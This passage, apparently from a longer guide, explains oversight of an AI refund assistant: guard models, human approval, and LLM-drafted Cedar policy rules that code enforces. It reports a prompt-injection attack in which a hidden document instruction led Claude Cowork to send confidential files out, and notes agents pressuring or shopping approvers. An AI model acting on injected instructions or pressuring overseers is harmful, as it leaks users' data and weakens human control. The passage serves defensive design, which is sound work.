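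The shop can use both if the guard can reject refunds but can't approve any that the rules forbid. Earlier, the £50 limit and a 0.2% error rate put the expected loss at no more than £1,000 a day. A guard that caught 90% of the wrong refunds would reduce this to £100. If an attacker then learned to fool the guard every time, the loss would return to £1,000 at that error rate, no worse than without the guard. But if the guard could approve a £500 refund as an exception, every mistake could cost ten times the £50 limit.

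### People as approvers

A manager who approves refunds is also a non-deterministic component. They may decide the same request differently late on a Friday, and the log won't record that they were tired, in a hurry or had just approved thirty similar requests.

Rare errors encourage careless approval. If staff see 400 refund requests a day and 0.2% of them are wrong, most days will have one wrong request or none. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading will be right 99.8% of the time, and nothing they see during the working day will show them what checking would have changed.

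Too many interruptions can also lead people to remove a control. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports from field testing that overly strict policies make agents so much less useful that developers may disable the protections entirely. The paper gives no figures for this, but in its tests on recorded runs of a medical agent, a rule requiring confirmation before any change to a record blocked an action 416 times, and in a hospital each block could have meant asking a busy doctor for confirmation.

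Ordinary users may not know what to look for either. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with a user's files. Security researchers hid an instruction in a document, and the agent sent confidential files to an internet address that its sandbox allowed, without needing anyone's approval. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that it was unfair to tell people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions.

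The shop can make approval more reliable in several ways:

- Ask rarely. If the refund code pays everything up to £50 automatically, staff see only the exceptions and have time to read them.
- Show the manager the payment record and the customer's own words. If the manager reads only the assistant's summary, a mistake in the summary will mislead both of them.
- Treat a rejection as final for that request. Otherwise, the assistant could send it to one manager after another until someone agrees. In the AISI incident, the maintainer held firm under pressure from an agent, but another person might not have.
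- Let a request expire if nobody answers.
- Occasionally include a wrong request on purpose, with the payment disconnected, and count how many staff approve. If they approve 3 of 60, the estimated miss rate is 5%, although with so few tests it could easily be 10%.

The failures of a guard model and a manager can also be correlated. A manager who knows that software has already checked a request may read it less carefully, so the two together could miss more than one would expect from their separate miss rates.

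### Rules that a model drafts and code enforces

One compromise is to have a language model draft rules once from a written policy. A person then reviews the rules, and ordinary code enforces them. The model may draft different rules on different runs, but the code applies the same approved rules to every request.

Mondl and colleagues built software for the drafting and enforcement. It takes the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the organisation's policy documents, and proceeds as follows:

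1. Ordinary code turns the tool descriptions into a schema that lists the actions and fields a rule may mention.
2. A language model drafts rules in Cedar, a language for access policies that Amazon released as open source.
3. Ordinary code checks the draft for syntax errors, fields that don't exist, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect.
4. Other language models judge whether the rules match the meaning of the original policy.
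5. If either check finds a problem, the drafting model receives the criticism and tries again.

When the agent runs, the policy software checks each proposed action against the finished rules. If the software encounters an error, it blocks the action.

The test used an invented policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. An earlier research team had written code by hand for 23 of the rules, and Mondl and colleagues report that their software covered substantially more. They replayed recorded runs through the drafted rules and some extra rules that a model had copied from the earlier team's code. The combined set blocked all 99 runs in which an agent under adversarial instructions tried to change a record, and 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent on an ordinary task tried to.

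A single rule forbidding all changes would have caught the same 99 adversarial runs, so the result doesn't show that the rules can tell good actions from bad ones. The comparison may be harsh, because some of the ordinary runs broke the policy. Agents in a replay also can't respond to a rejection by asking for the missing confirmation, as a live agent could. The test measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether a hospital could work with them. All three researchers work for Sondera, the company that published the enforcement software.

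The main danger is a wrong rule. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds of up to £50 per order, but the model writes the rule as £50 per item. The rule is valid Cedar, contradicts nothing and has an effect, so it passes the checks done by ordinary code. The models that judge its meaning might reject it, but the loop can give the same misreading several chances to pass. Once in force, the rule would approve a £200 refund on a four-item order every time.

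A reviewer is more likely to catch this mistake than a manager is to catch one bad refund among hundreds, because the reviewer reads the rules once, without a customer waiting. Mondl and colleagues chose Cedar partly because people can read it, but their experiment did not test human review. Reading 88 rules is tiring, so the shop should also test them. One order with four items would expose the mistake, and the shop can again use last year's refunds to check whether the rules are too strict.

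The drafted text alone cannot enforce some rules. Cedar does not store earlier requests, so a limit of one refund per order works only if the shop's own code supplies the order's refund status with each refund request.

If the shop changes even one sentence of its refund policy and has the model draft the rules again, the model may reword other rules, including ones a person has already approved. The reviewer therefore has to compare the whole new set with the old one, and the shop has to repeat its tests before the new rules take effect.
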